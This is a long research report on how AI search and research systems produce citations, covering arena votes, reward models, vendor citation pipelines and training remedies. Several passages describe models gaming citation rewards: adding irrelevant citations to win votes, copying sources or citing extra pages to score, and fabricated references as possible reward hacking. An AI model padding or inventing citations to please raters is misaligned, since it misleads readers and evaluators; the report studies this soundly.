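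Warnings can also reduce trust overall. Li and Aral highlighted doubtful statements in orange and, in one version, well-supported ones in green. Both versions reduced trust compared with plain text. The researchers had removed the links from these answers, so people who became suspicious had no source to open. Warnings may work better beside links, but this needs a larger test, ideally with warnings that appear more often when the model is wrong.

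### Votes on whole answers

Users' votes on LMArena, the platform behind Strauss and colleagues' data, provide a different kind of evidence. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes on models with web search. They wanted to know which features of an answer go with winning. Simply counting wins would mislead, because a strong model might win for other reasons and also happen to cite more. They therefore used a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of the models and the effect of the features together:

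1. Each language model *m* gets an unknown strength *s*.
2. For each pair of answers, the software calculates the difference *d* in a feature, such as the number of citations, and puts it on a standard scale.
3. It predicts the chance that the voter prefers answer A to answer B as σ(*s*_A − *s*_B + γ*d*), where σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
4. It adjusts the strengths and the coefficient γ until the predictions fit the actual votes as closely as possible.

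A positive γ means answers with more of the feature tend to win, even after allowing for which models wrote them. For the number of citations, γ was 0.209. If two models are equally strong and one answer's citation count is one unit higher on the standard scale, that answer's predicted chance of winning is σ(0.209), or 55%.

Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model judge whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim beside it. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of claims with a supporting citation and 0.273 for the number with an irrelevant one, so one more unit of either raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

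Some of the irrelevant citations led to loosely related pages, or accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the source. A voter might reasonably find such pages useful. Answers that make more claims also have room for more citations of both kinds, and voters tended to prefer longer answers (γ = 0.334). Irrelevant citations were associated with winning, but the analysis, which Miroyan and colleagues describe as purely correlational, does not show that adding one to an answer would win votes.

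Voters also tended to prefer answers that cited social media and community sites, and to reject answers that cited Wikipedia. These preferences may be reasonable, since an encyclopedia article is a poor source for last night's football result. But they give little reason to expect voters to penalise the unsuitable sources that Seo and colleagues often found.

### Votes by researchers

Researchers seem to vote differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, collected 20,832 votes on answers to scientific questions and used the same statistical method. The votes initially came from 102 researchers, each with at least two publications and an hour of training.

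| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | +0.285 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Length | +0.334 | +0.141 |

In SciArena, citations that didn't support the text counted against an answer about as much as supporting ones counted for it. The total number of citations hardly mattered.

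Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of these votes with more controls. They controlled for answer length, the amount of content that appeared in only one answer, and differences between models, subjects and types of question. They measured the variety of citations by their entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each source's share of the citations in an answer. For example, four citations to four different papers have an entropy of 2, while three citations to one paper and one to another have an entropy of 0.81.

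An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

This figure and the small positive coefficient for the number of citations in the original analysis measure different things, so they need not conflict. An answer that cites four papers once each has the same variety as one that cites them three times each, so with variety held constant, a higher number of citations partly means more repetition. The −3.5 points may therefore reflect readers' impatience with seeing the same papers repeatedly. Citing a new paper would usually increase both the number and the variety, and its overall effect could be positive or negative.

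The pattern also appeared in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, where the effects were +11.7 points for variety and −6.5 for number. Answers lost 10.1 points when their citation markers didn't match their reference list, so these judges noticed at least one kind of careless citing.

### Why the votes differ

The researchers who voted on SciArena judged answers to questions that called for expertise, and many could probably recognise a paper that didn't fit. SciArena's citations also gave authors and years, so an expert could sometimes judge a source without opening it. Visitors to Search Arena asked about topics from shopping to current events, and often didn't know the subject. They could learn little from a link to an unfamiliar website without clicking it. SciArena's voters could also open the cited papers, but neither project reports how often voters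 opened sources. The gap could therefore be explained by a difference in expertise or by a difference in how often voters checked the sources.

The systems also differed in how models got their sources. SciArena gave both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers, so extra citations didn't mean a model had searched more. In Search Arena, the models ran their own searches, and those that retrieved more pages also tended to cite more. Voters there may have been responding to the better information from a wider search rather than to the number of citations.

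Length is another possible explanation, because longer answers usually contain more citations, but its effect was inconsistent even among researchers. In the reanalysis of SciArena, longer answers had no clear advantage, while in ResearchQA an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points.

To distinguish between these explanations, we would need an experiment in which researchers and casual users judge the same pairs of answers, with supporting or irrelevant citations added at random. Some participants could see the relevant passage from each source, and others only the link. Ando and Harada's test of isolated sentences can't distinguish between the explanations because it measured where people want a source, not whether they notice a bad one.

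### Training on casual votes

Developers use such votes to train models as well as to rank them. They often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. If the votes came from casual users who favour irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, the language model could learn to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

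The decision rule gives a rough idea of the incentive to cite if we treat the coefficients as the value of a single citation, ignoring that each feature has its own scale, and assume that clutter does no harm. With SciArena's figures, a sound citation gains 0.155 and an unsound one loses 0.154, so citing is worthwhile if the chance that the citation is sound is above about 50%. With Search Arena's figures, a sound citation gains 0.285 and an unsound one gains 0.273, so citing is always worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues criticised benchmarks for not penalising wrong answers, but in Search Arena unsound citations gain almost as much as sound ones.

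Irrelevant citations may not themselves cause people to vote for an answer, but a model judge could still learn to favor them. Hou and colleagues point out that such a judge can learn to rely on a feature that merely accompanies human preferences. If long, thorough answers win and also contain more irrelevant citations, a reward model may give answers higher scores for the citations. The language model can then raise its score by adding citations without doing the thorough work. Nakano and colleagues had a similar worry about WebGPT in 2021.

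None of these voting studies trained a language model on the votes, so they show an incentive to add citations but not whether training on votes leads models to add more. Not every reward model favours answers with more citations. Hou and colleagues used four open-weight models to judge the SciArena pairs, including Skywork, which was trained specifically to judge answers. The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed with an increase of one standard deviation.

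| Judge | More varied citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | No clear effect |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 |

A language model trained to score well with Skywork might cite too little, while one trained to score well with Gemma would have no clear incentive to cite less. The incentive to cite therefore depends on which model judge replaces the human raters. Model judges' agreement with people is also limited. The best model judge that Zhao and colleagues tested chose the same answer as the researchers 65.1% of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other 82% of the time.

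The judges in the reanalysis couldn't open the sources. When Hou and colleagues shuffled the words in the titles of an answer's references or changed the years, all four judges became 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer that answer. When they swapped the web addresses so that titles pointed to the wrong pages, the drop was only 2 to 4 points, and statistically significant for just two of the judges. Training a model on such judgements would reward references that look right much more than references that lead to the right page.

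Hou and colleagues suggest giving human raters clear criteria for judging citations, along with tools that show the relevant passage from each source. They also suggest giving model judges access to the cited documents. These changes would make each judgement slower and more expensive, but raters could then penalise a citation that doesn't support its sentence.

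## How open-weight and closed systems produce citations

A rater can check a citation quickly if the system shows the passage behind it, which requires software that has kept track of that passage. The citation pipeline consists of the steps that put a source link in front of the reader. The model carries out some of these steps, the surrounding software carries out others, and the operator (the company or person who builds a product on the model) controls the rest.

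Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its maker's service. This difference applies only to the model, not to the search tool used with it. A company can run an open-weight model in a product without disclosing anything about the product's search, and a researcher can connect a closed model to a search tool with public code.

### One question through the pipeline

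Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who give Claude access to the web, uses the example of asking when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. Answering such a question takes seven steps. Steps 3 to 6 below follow the general pattern in OpenAI's guide to citation formatting.

1. The model decides whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for information that may have changed and answers established facts directly. Shannon's birth date is an established fact, so the model could answer from memory, without a web citation. In the example, it searches for "claude shannon birth date".
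2. A search engine returns pages, here Shannon's Wikipedia article, and software fetches their text.
3. Software splits the text into passages and gives each one an identifier.
4. The model writes its answer and adds a marker with an identifier after the claim.
5. Software looks up the identifier and replaces the marker with a title and web address.
6. Software removes citations that fail its checks, such as those whose identifier matches nothing.
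7. The product displays the link.

| Step | Who decides | What an operator can inspect with a closed service | With an open-weight model and the operator's own software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search or not | The model, unless the operator forces or forbids a search | The queries | The queries and the model's calculations |
| Fetch | The search engine, within any limits the operator sets | Some or all of the addresses | Everything, if the operator also runs the search engine |
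| Split and number | Software | Only documents the operator supplied | Everything |
| Write with markers | The model | The finished text | The text and the model's calculations |
| Match markers | Software | The result | Everything |
| Filter | The service and the operator | The operator's own filter | Everything |
| Display | The operator | Everything | Everything |

Readers normally see only the last step, and even the operator may see little of the evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The service returns up to 150 characters of the cited text. Here the excerpt gives Shannon's dates and professions but ends before any mention of Petoskey, so someone who sees only the excerpt can check his birth date but not his birthplace.

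### What closed services disclose

OpenAI's *Web search* says that developers receive each citation as an annotation with a web address, a title and the citation's position in the answer. They must display these citations as prominent, clickable links. They can also request a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. In early 2025, Strauss and colleagues found little in OpenAI's logs besides the cited pages. The fuller list would let them measure the attribution gap more fairly, although outsiders can't verify that it is complete.

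OpenAI recommends that developers who supply their own documents have the model write only an identifier, such as "block5", and use software to turn it into a link. The markers it recommends closely resemble those in the models' training. OpenAI warns that unfamiliar formats cause citation errors, especially when the task is hard or reasoning effort is low. A developer who invents a new format may therefore get citation errors from an otherwise reliable model.

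The operator's instructions also affect which sources the model cites and where. One of OpenAI's sample prompts places citations at the end of a paragraph, while another places them at the end of the supported sentence. Placement matters for audits such as the one by Onweller and colleagues, whose software had to estimate how many sentences each citation covered. Two of OpenAI's optional rules on source quality conflict. One requires the model to ignore less reputable sites unless they are the only source, and the other forbids ignoring a relevant source because of its low quality.

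Anthropic's Citations feature splits documents into sentences, which the model cites by position. Anthropic's May 2026 documentation guarantees that these pointers are valid. The November version describes the same mechanism but omits the guarantee. Another Anthropic guide states that the feature won't cite documents or locations that the developer didn't provide.

Some claims may lack citations even when the pointers are valid. In the November version, Anthropic advises developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has a citation, because the service doesn't guarantee it. If a prompt asks only for JSON, a format for structured data, the answer may contain few citations or none. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Grounds Claude Outputs with New Seamless Citations Feature* reports that the feature outperformed most custom systems in Anthropic's internal tests and raised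 recall by up to 15%. This is the best case, so the typical gain may be much smaller.

In the format Google documented in June 2026, the API returned "grounding metadata" separately from the answer, with one list of web sources and another linking stretches of text to them. In the October version, Google attaches citations to the text as annotations, much as OpenAI does. An auditor who reads only the answer's text will still miss the citations. The October format also includes the search queries and the cited links, but the documented fields don't include pages the model read without citing, so nobody can calculate an attribution gap from them.

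Google also used to return a confidence score between 0 and 1 that estimated how well each source supported its claim, according to *GroundingMetadata*, a Google reference page for developers. An operator could have tested whether this score was a good estimate of *q* and hidden citations below a threshold. But for Gemini 2.5 and later models, the list of scores is empty.

Google leaves operators to insert the links, and a small error can put one beside the wrong claim. In the June example, the metadata places the end of the first sentence at position 85, but that sentence has only 56 characters, so the sample code would insert its link in the middle of the next sentence. The reference page also gives positions in bytes, while the sample code counts characters. The two counts are usually the same in plain English text, but an accented letter or a Chinese character takes more than one byte.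 An operator who treats byte positions as character positions will then put links too late in the text, possibly after the wrong sentence.

Perplexity's Sonar models come with search built in. According to TanStack's *Perplexity Search*, documentation for a software library, they don't accept a developer's own tools, though developers can buy Perplexity's search results separately and give them to another model. *Sonar*, by the reseller AIsa, lists separate fields for citations and search results. Another library, LlamaIndex, has a "search classifier" setting that is off by default. If the classifier decides whether a question needs a search, as its name suggests, leaving it off would help explain why only 2% of the Sonar answers in Strauss and colleagues' sample had no page in the log.

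None of these fields shows exactly what the model read on the web. Anthropic encrypts the text of search results, so developers can't read it, though they must send it back to continue a conversation. An auditor has to fetch the page again, and it may have changed or become unavailable. With newer versions of the tool, Claude can also write code that filters the results before reading them, so a page may appear in the search results even if the model read only a few lines of it, or none.

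### What open weights add

Open weights let researchers examine step 4, in which the model writes the citation marker. Van Dort and Heuss could trace and alter a citation inside Llama because they had its weights. Operators can also keep a copy of the weights and repeat a test years later. OpenAI, by contrast, shut down its GPT-4o search preview models on July 23, 2026, so researchers can no longer rerun audits of them.

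A model's weights don't include a search engine or the software that turns citation markers into links. For example, Llama Stack's *fix* changed Meta's open-source server software in 2025 to return answers in OpenAI's format. Other programs expected a list of annotations, so the developers added an empty one and noted that nothing filled it yet. A product built on that version would show no citations from the list, however well its model could cite, but an operator could find the reason in the public code.

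Developers can also train an open-weight model to cite, as Cohere did with Command R+. Wallat and colleagues could test that model by planting words in its documents because they chose the documents themselves. Researchers could run the same test on a closed model that accepts documents, so much of what we want to know about citations depends on access to the documents rather than the weights.

OLMoTrace requires a third kind of openness, published training data, to trace an answer that a model gives from memory. Someone who downloads a Llama or Qwen model gets the weights but not the training data. They can measure how likely the model is to write a certain reference, but can't search for the documents where it may have learned that reference.

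### Preventing invented links

A system can prevent invented links by taking every address from a software-controlled list. The model can still make other mistakes, which depend on the system's design.

| Design | Can the model invent a link? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the full web address | Yes | Anything |
| The model writes an identifier, and software looks it up | Not if software discards identifiers without a match | The model chooses the wrong passage |
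| Software lets the model write only identifiers on the list | No | The model chooses the wrong passage |
| Software lists every passage it retrieved | No | The list includes passages that the answer didn't use |
| The model chooses a database record, and software copies it | No | The model chooses the wrong record |

The second design depends on the lookup. OpenAI's sample prompt tells the model not to invent identifiers, but a prompt can't guarantee this, so software has to check each one. When the lookup fails, the answer can contain a raw marker with no matching link. One user reports this in *Web Search API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, and suspects that the cause was a setting that forces answers into a fixed data format.

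The third design prevents the model from generating identifiers that aren't on the list. An open-source library called citeformer does this by accepting only the numbers of the listed sources. Suppose the list has five passages, and the model's next step has a 60% probability of being a marker to passage 7, 20% to passage 1, 10% to passage 2, and 10% of being no marker. Software sets the probability for passage 7 to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.4, so the model now cites passage 1 with a probability of 50% and passage 2 with 25%. If the operator requires a citation, these figures rise to 67% and 33%.

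In this example, the restriction turns an obviously false citation into one that leads to a real page. If the model would have cited passage 7 because it had no good source, the reader is worse off, since a working link is harder to recognise as wrong. An operator who restricts the identifiers should therefore let the model omit the citation.

Cloudflare's *Show source citations in responses* describes the fourth design. Its software retrieves passages before the model writes, then lists the documents they came from, with repeated passages grouped together. The attribution gap is zero because the system cites everything it retrieves. The list doesn't show which source supports which sentence, and it may include documents the model ignored.

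These guarantees apply only to links that come from the list. If a product also makes addresses in the model's own text clickable, the model can still invent one. This may be one reason why Rao and colleagues found that answers from products with search included addresses that probably never existed. A page on the list may also have disappeared since the search engine last visited it. When developers supply the search results, Anthropic attaches the source and title they provide, so any mistakes in the developers' database will appear in the citations.

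In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) tested the fifth design with DBLP, a database of computer science publications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 104 vague requests, such as one for Grassi's 2025 paper on a computer virus, and had to produce a full bibliographic entry for each.

In one version, the model searched only the web. In another, it searched DBLP and wrote the entry itself. In the third, it searched DBLP and passed the identifier of its chosen record to software, which copied the record directly into a file. Szeider compares this to a shopping cart, because the model adds each record as soon as it finds it and doesn't have to remember the identifier later. The table shows averages over three runs.

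| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the entry | DBLP, software copies the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, everything correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, false details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Copying the record eliminated false and missing details. With web search, the model had changed the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers. But with copying, 15.7% of the requests still produced an entry with accurate details for the wrong paper.

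Szeider attributes the wrong papers to ambiguous requests, because their share was similar in all three versions. But web search often found nothing, and 27% of the entries it did produce were for the wrong paper, compared with 16% for copying, so the search method probably mattered too. The test also favours DBLP, because Szeider took both the papers and the correct entries from it. A model searching DBLP for a book or a medical study might find nothing.

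### Ten models without tools

Researchers have to remove the search tools to compare the models themselves. Naser's test of references generated from memory included five open-weight and five closed models. At the stricter threshold, the software classed 41.3% of references from the open-weight models as hallucinated, compared with 42.3% from the closed ones.

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but mainly because there were so many references. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association on a scale from 0 to 1. For two groups and two outcomes, it is

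V = √(χ² / *n*),

where χ² measures how far the counts differ from what we would expect if the groups had the same rate, and *n* is the number of references. Here χ² is about 7.3 and *n* is 69,557, so V is 0.010, which is close to no association. The p-value also treats the references as independent, although they came from only ten models.

These percentages give more weight to models that wrote more references. The two GPT-5 models had the lowest hallucination rates but wrote less than half as many references as most of the others. If each model counts equally, the average is 41.5% for open-weight models and 37.1% for closed ones, which reverses the order. At the lower threshold, which is a better indicator of whether a work exists, the two averages are almost identical, at 17.1% and 17.2%.

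Differences within each group were much larger. At the stricter threshold, the models with the lowest and highest hallucination rates, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were both closed. GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5. In the two families where Naser could compare sizes, the larger model did better.

For these ten models, knowing whether the weights are public therefore barely helps a user predict how often a model invents references. The best open-weight and closed models of late 2026 may still differ in quality. Naser points out that the closed group included two particularly strong models and the open-weight group had no equivalent. With other models, the comparison could favour either side.

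### A research system on a laptop

An operator can also run the whole pipeline on one computer. In July, Chaganti (2026) did this on a laptop with 24 GB of memory in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, using Qwen3-4B, a Chinese open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. In each of 63 tasks, the system received the title and abstract of a recent paper on machine learning or language technology as its question, and had to write a short report with citations.

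1. The system plans search queries for the question.
2. Two search programs, one matching words and one matching meaning, look through a fixed collection of 1,062 documents, and software merges their rankings.
3. Software shows the model the first 400 to 1,500 characters of each source.
4. The model writes the report and labels sentences with the sources they draw on.
5. A separate entailment model judges whether each cited source supports its claim.

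For comparison, Chaganti also skipped the search and gave the model the papers that the original authors had cited, about 18 per task. All of these were in the collection, so if one went uncited, either the search had missed it or the model had left it out. Chaganti calls the share of supported claims "faithfulness", but it measures citation correctness, since the experiment didn't test whether the model had used the source.

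"Coverage" in the table is the share of supported claims multiplied by the share of the original authors' papers that the report cited, averaged over the tasks.

| Characters shown per source | Claims supported, with search | Coverage, with search | Claims supported, with the authors' papers | Coverage, with the authors' papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6% | 0.179 | 36.7% | 0.225 |
| 800 | 55.4% | 0.216 | 51.3% | 0.309 |
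| 1,200 | 57.2% | 0.219 | 52.4% | 0.301 |
| 1,500 | 58.1% | 0.222 | 58.0% | 0.328 |

Showing the model more of each source made its citations more accurate, and with 1,500 characters per source it did equally well on both sets of papers. Accuracy also improved when a second entailment model scored the citations, but the two sets then differed by four percentage points. The change added only about 235 output tokens per report, and each task still took about 45 seconds.

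Coverage with search stayed low because the search missed most of the relevant papers. It found 43.2% of the papers that the authors had cited, and the model cited about 92% of those, so coverage was about 0.432 × 0.92 = 0.40. Reading more of each source can't recover the papers that the search missed. Still, the authors' reference list is a strict standard, since another paper may support the same claim equally well.

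Chaganti also tried repairing finished reports by deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them or attaching other sources. In these shorter reports, support rose from 43.7% to between 65.9% and 68.9%, but the share of the authors' papers cited fell from 38.5% to less than 30%. Coverage was slightly higher after each repair (0.184 to 0.197, compared with 0.168), but Chaganti concludes that no repair improved it and doesn't report whether the difference could be due to chance.

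It is unclear whether the amount of text or its position made the difference. The first 400 characters of a paper may cover little more than the title and the start of the abstract, while the first 1,500 may reach the findings. Even 1,500 characters is only a small part of each paper, but the laptop's settings left little room for more. 18 sources of that length take up roughly 6,700 of the 8,192 available tokens, assuming four characters per token.

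At best, about 42% of cited claims lacked support, and more than half of all sentences had no citation. Chaganti concludes that the system isn't yet reliable. But unlike with a closed research product, an operator can see exactly where it fails. If a report leaves out an important paper, the operator can check the records to see whether the search missed it or the model didn't cite it.

### Why bare models and products aren't comparable

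In Szeider's experiment, the same model produced a perfect entry almost three times as often in one pipeline as in another, which shows how much the surrounding software matters. If one pipeline had used an open-weight model and the other a closed one, we might have wrongly attributed the difference to the weights.

The same mistake is easy to make with published results. The main difference between Naser's figures for open-weight models and Rao and colleagues' much better figures for closed products is that only the closed products had search. A model's name can also mislead readers. Ando and Harada point out that closed services may add tools or agent-like procedures to the model, whereas the direct access they used for their own tests did not. Results from testing GPT-5 through direct access therefore may not apply to ChatGPT, or vice versa.

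Two research systems with search aren't necessarily comparable either. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, the cited page supported the facts in 76.8% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5. The figure for Chaganti's laptop system was 58.1%, but the two studies used different judges, and Claude searched the live web while the laptop system used a fixed collection and received only the opening of each source. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B reached 24.4% in Onweller and colleagues' audit, although it is about 30 times as large as the laptop's model, Qwen3-4B. Because the two studies' figures don't measure the same thing, this gap doesn't show that the smaller model cites more accurately.

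Outsiders still don't know how closed services rank pages, which passages they give the model, or which citations they remove before returning an answer. Google says Gemini handles the whole process of searching and citing, but doesn't explain whether the model writes its citations along with the text or a second program adds them afterwards.

Researchers can test some of this from outside by changing facts in the documents they give a closed model, or by connecting different models to the same public software. Szeider's server works with any system that supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, so open-weight and closed models could receive the same 104 requests and search the same database. Because software copies the records, any difference in the number of wrong papers would come from how the models searched and which papers they chose.

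## Tests of remedies: training, later attachment and checking

Copying records from a database, as in Szeider's test, prevents false details, but the model can still choose the wrong paper. Other remedies are meant to improve how a model chooses sources or decides whether to cite. This report has already discussed preference training, scaled activations and the link checker urlhealth, and the table compares six more.

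| Remedy | What it improves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the effect of removing cited text | The source chosen | 2,000 training questions and a model that can already cite |
| Rewards for citations in research agents | The source chosen, and in one design the choice to cite | A second model has to judge every practice answer |
| Attaching sources after writing | The source chosen, on some tests | A second pass over each answer |
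| Correcting finished references | Only the form | A database lookup and a revision |
| Deciding where to cite before searching | The choice to cite and the source chosen | Tens of thousands of training paragraphs |
| Refusing to answer without a source | The choice to answer | Lost answers |

### SelfCite: removing the cited text

In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to cite better without human labels or a second model as judge. They reasoned that the model should be less likely to generate a statement when the cited text is removed, and still likely to generate it when only the cited text remains.

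1. Software splits a long document into numbered sentences. The model answers a question about the document and cites sentence numbers after each statement.
2. For each statement, the model generates ten candidate citations. Fewer than five different ones remain on average after software removes duplicates.
3. Software deletes the cited sentences from the document and measures how far the statement's log-probability drops.
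4. It then keeps only the cited sentences and measures how well the log-probability holds up.
5. It adds the two results and picks the candidate with the highest total.
6. For training, the answer with its original citations becomes the rejected output, and the same answer with the best citations becomes the preferred one. The training method is a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model.

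If *C* is the document, *E* the cited sentences and *s* the statement, the total simplifies to

score = log *P*(*s* | *E*) − log *P*(*s* | *C* without *E*).

Suppose the statement has a log-probability of −2 with the whole document, −8 without the cited sentences and −2.5 with only those sentences. The drop is 6 and the hold is −0.5, so the score is 5.5.

Now suppose the model cites the entire document. Deleting the cited text leaves nothing, and the log-probability falls to, say, −9. Keeping only the cited text changes nothing, so the log-probability stays at −2 and the score is −2 + 9 = 7. The score therefore favours citing everything, which would be useless to a reader.

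Chuang and colleagues discarded most candidates that cited more than 384 tokens. But the winning citations were still slightly longer than the originals, so a model trained on the pairs could learn that longer citations are better. To prevent this, they added random nearby sentences to the shorter rejected citations until both versions cited the same number of sentences. The table shows the effect on HotpotQA's multi-document questions, but the lengths are averages over all five test sets.

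| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| No training, always pick the longest candidate | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Trained without balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| Trained with balancing | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |

Without balancing, the model cited almost twice as much text as before and its F1 score fell. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 had a similar effect. Citations grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4.

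Across all five test sets, training raised F1 from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates. Its answers stayed about as accurate as before. Anthropic's Citations feature, using the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81.3.

The method was cheap partly because the starting model had already been trained on 45,000 examples produced with the help of other companies' models. When Chuang and colleagues replaced these with automatically generated examples, the final F1 was 71.5. Answer accuracy also fell, from 71.7 to 64.7, mostly before the preference training began.

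SelfCite improves which sentences a model cites, but gives little guidance on when to leave a citation out. If the document makes no difference to a statement, any citation scores about zero, the same as no citation. Chuang and colleagues want citations to identify the text that the model used, but GPT-4o graded only whether the cited text supported the statement. Removing text is also a weak test of whether the model used it if the model remembers the fact, as Abbas and colleagues found. The results therefore show that SelfCite makes citations more correct, and it may also make them more faithful.

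### Rewards for citations

In reinforcement learning, a model produces practice answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) applied this to Llama 2 models that had first been trained on ChatGPT's output. Separate rewards for parts of an answer raised citation recall and precision without making the answers less correct, and worked better than one reward for the whole answer. The small models came close to ChatGPT or did better.

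Newer systems reward research agents, which also have to find their own sources. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge model checks cited claims for support and also decides whether uncited claims needed a source, so the reward affects the choice to cite. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines two scores:

citation reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × format.

If both scores run from 0 to 1, a report with perfectly formatted but unsupported citations gets 0.4, the same as a report with a support score of 0.67 and no credit for format.

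Rewarding an agent for statements that its sources support also has a weakness. The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to the relevant part of the source, so an agent could score well by copying. Liu and colleagues had already seen this problem in 2023. An agent could also score well by making only claims that are easy to support.

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to reward only evidence that leads to the answer. The earlier question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo can serve as an example.

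1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single facts with blanks, such as "the capital is ___" and "a coup took place in ___ on ___".
2. A judge model checks whether the agent's final response names what belongs in each blank.
3. The judge then checks whether the cited pages support each completed fact.
4. Software counts a supported fact only if shared names connect it to the agent's answer, directly or through other supported facts.
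5. The citation reward is the share of all facts that pass.

This reward gives a correct answer 0.7 points plus up to 0.3 for its citations, and a wrong answer nothing. The table shows how often a small agent with 4 billion parameters found the right answer on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions.

| Training | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1% |
| Reward for right answers only | 14.7% |
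| Full method | 17.5% |
| Without step 4 | 15.1% |
| Citation reward for wrong answers too | 13.3% |

Without step 4, agents learned to collect facts unrelated to their answers. When wrong answers could also earn the citation reward, the agent performed worse than it had before reinforcement learning. A larger agent scored 18.9% with the simple reward and 24.8% with the full method. On questions that all versions of the larger agent solved, the full method also raised the average number of supported facts from 5.3 to 6.6 out of about 10.

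Zhang and colleagues read at most 20 cited pages per response, because an agent could otherwise gain by citing large numbers of pages. An agent can still gain by citing extra pages up to that limit, because the judge considers all the cited pages together and doesn't penalize irrelevant pages or citations beside the wrong sentence. The trained agent cited only about four pages per answer, so it doesn't seem to have exploited this. The method also needs questions with known answers that a program can split into facts, and ordinary research requests rarely have such answers.

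*ATTRICITE* (2026) removes the incentive to cite more by having a small model choose just one paper for each passage. The model earns a reward only if it picks the paper that the original author cited. This trains the model to choose a source but not to decide whether a citation is needed, and it counts an equally good paper as a mistake.

Rewards could also partly explain why models fabricate references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open-weight models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before this training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained models but reduced it in the three original models. A program that scored answers only on surface features of their citations rated the trained models' output higher 86% of the time, because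 that output contained more citations.

Training that rewarded the appearance of scholarship could explain this, but so could training that only taught the model to follow instructions, since such a model would also produce more references when asked, including false ones. Naboulsi had predicted that training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, but didn't find this. To establish the cause, someone would have to train the same model with different rewards, for instance with and without a check that each reference exists.

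### Citing afterwards

Adding citations to a finished draft doesn't require retraining the model that wrote it. Saxena and colleagues compared this method with citing during writing, using four collections of questions and texts. They measured coverage, the share of the reference citations that appear in the output, and correctness, the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

| Test set | Coverage, during | Correctness, during | Coverage, after | Correctness, after |
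|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (questions with short passages) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (checking single claims) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Adding citations after writing clearly did better on ALCE than adding them during writing, but the results on scientific papers were almost identical. In a human check, all claims were supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of those with citations added during writing. The judges found hallucinated citations in 37% and 41% of cases, but they counted real sources outside the reference collection as hallucinated, so these aren't rates of invented works.

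The FEVER figures are hard to reconcile. By the paper's definitions, coverage and recall both measure the share of reference citations that the system found. With a recall of 27%, even perfect precision gives a harmonic mean of 2 × 0.27 / 1.27 = 43%, far below the 94% reported for correctness. Coverage and correctness must therefore use different sets of claims or different ways of counting. For example, correctness may leave out claims that received no citation.

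The ALCE result is also the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found in 2023. Their second pass only matched sentences to similar passages, while the newer one searches repeatedly and checks what it finds. The two studies also use different measures, so neither isolates the effect of timing. In the newer tests, search mattered more than timing. On FEVER, adding search raised correctness from 27% to 77% when citing was done during writing.

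A later check can also correct the details of a reference. Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a program that looks up a paper's identifier and returns the published record. In their best version, the model first searches and writes an entry, then revises it against the clibib record. The share of completely correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of changes made things worse, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and revised in a single stage.

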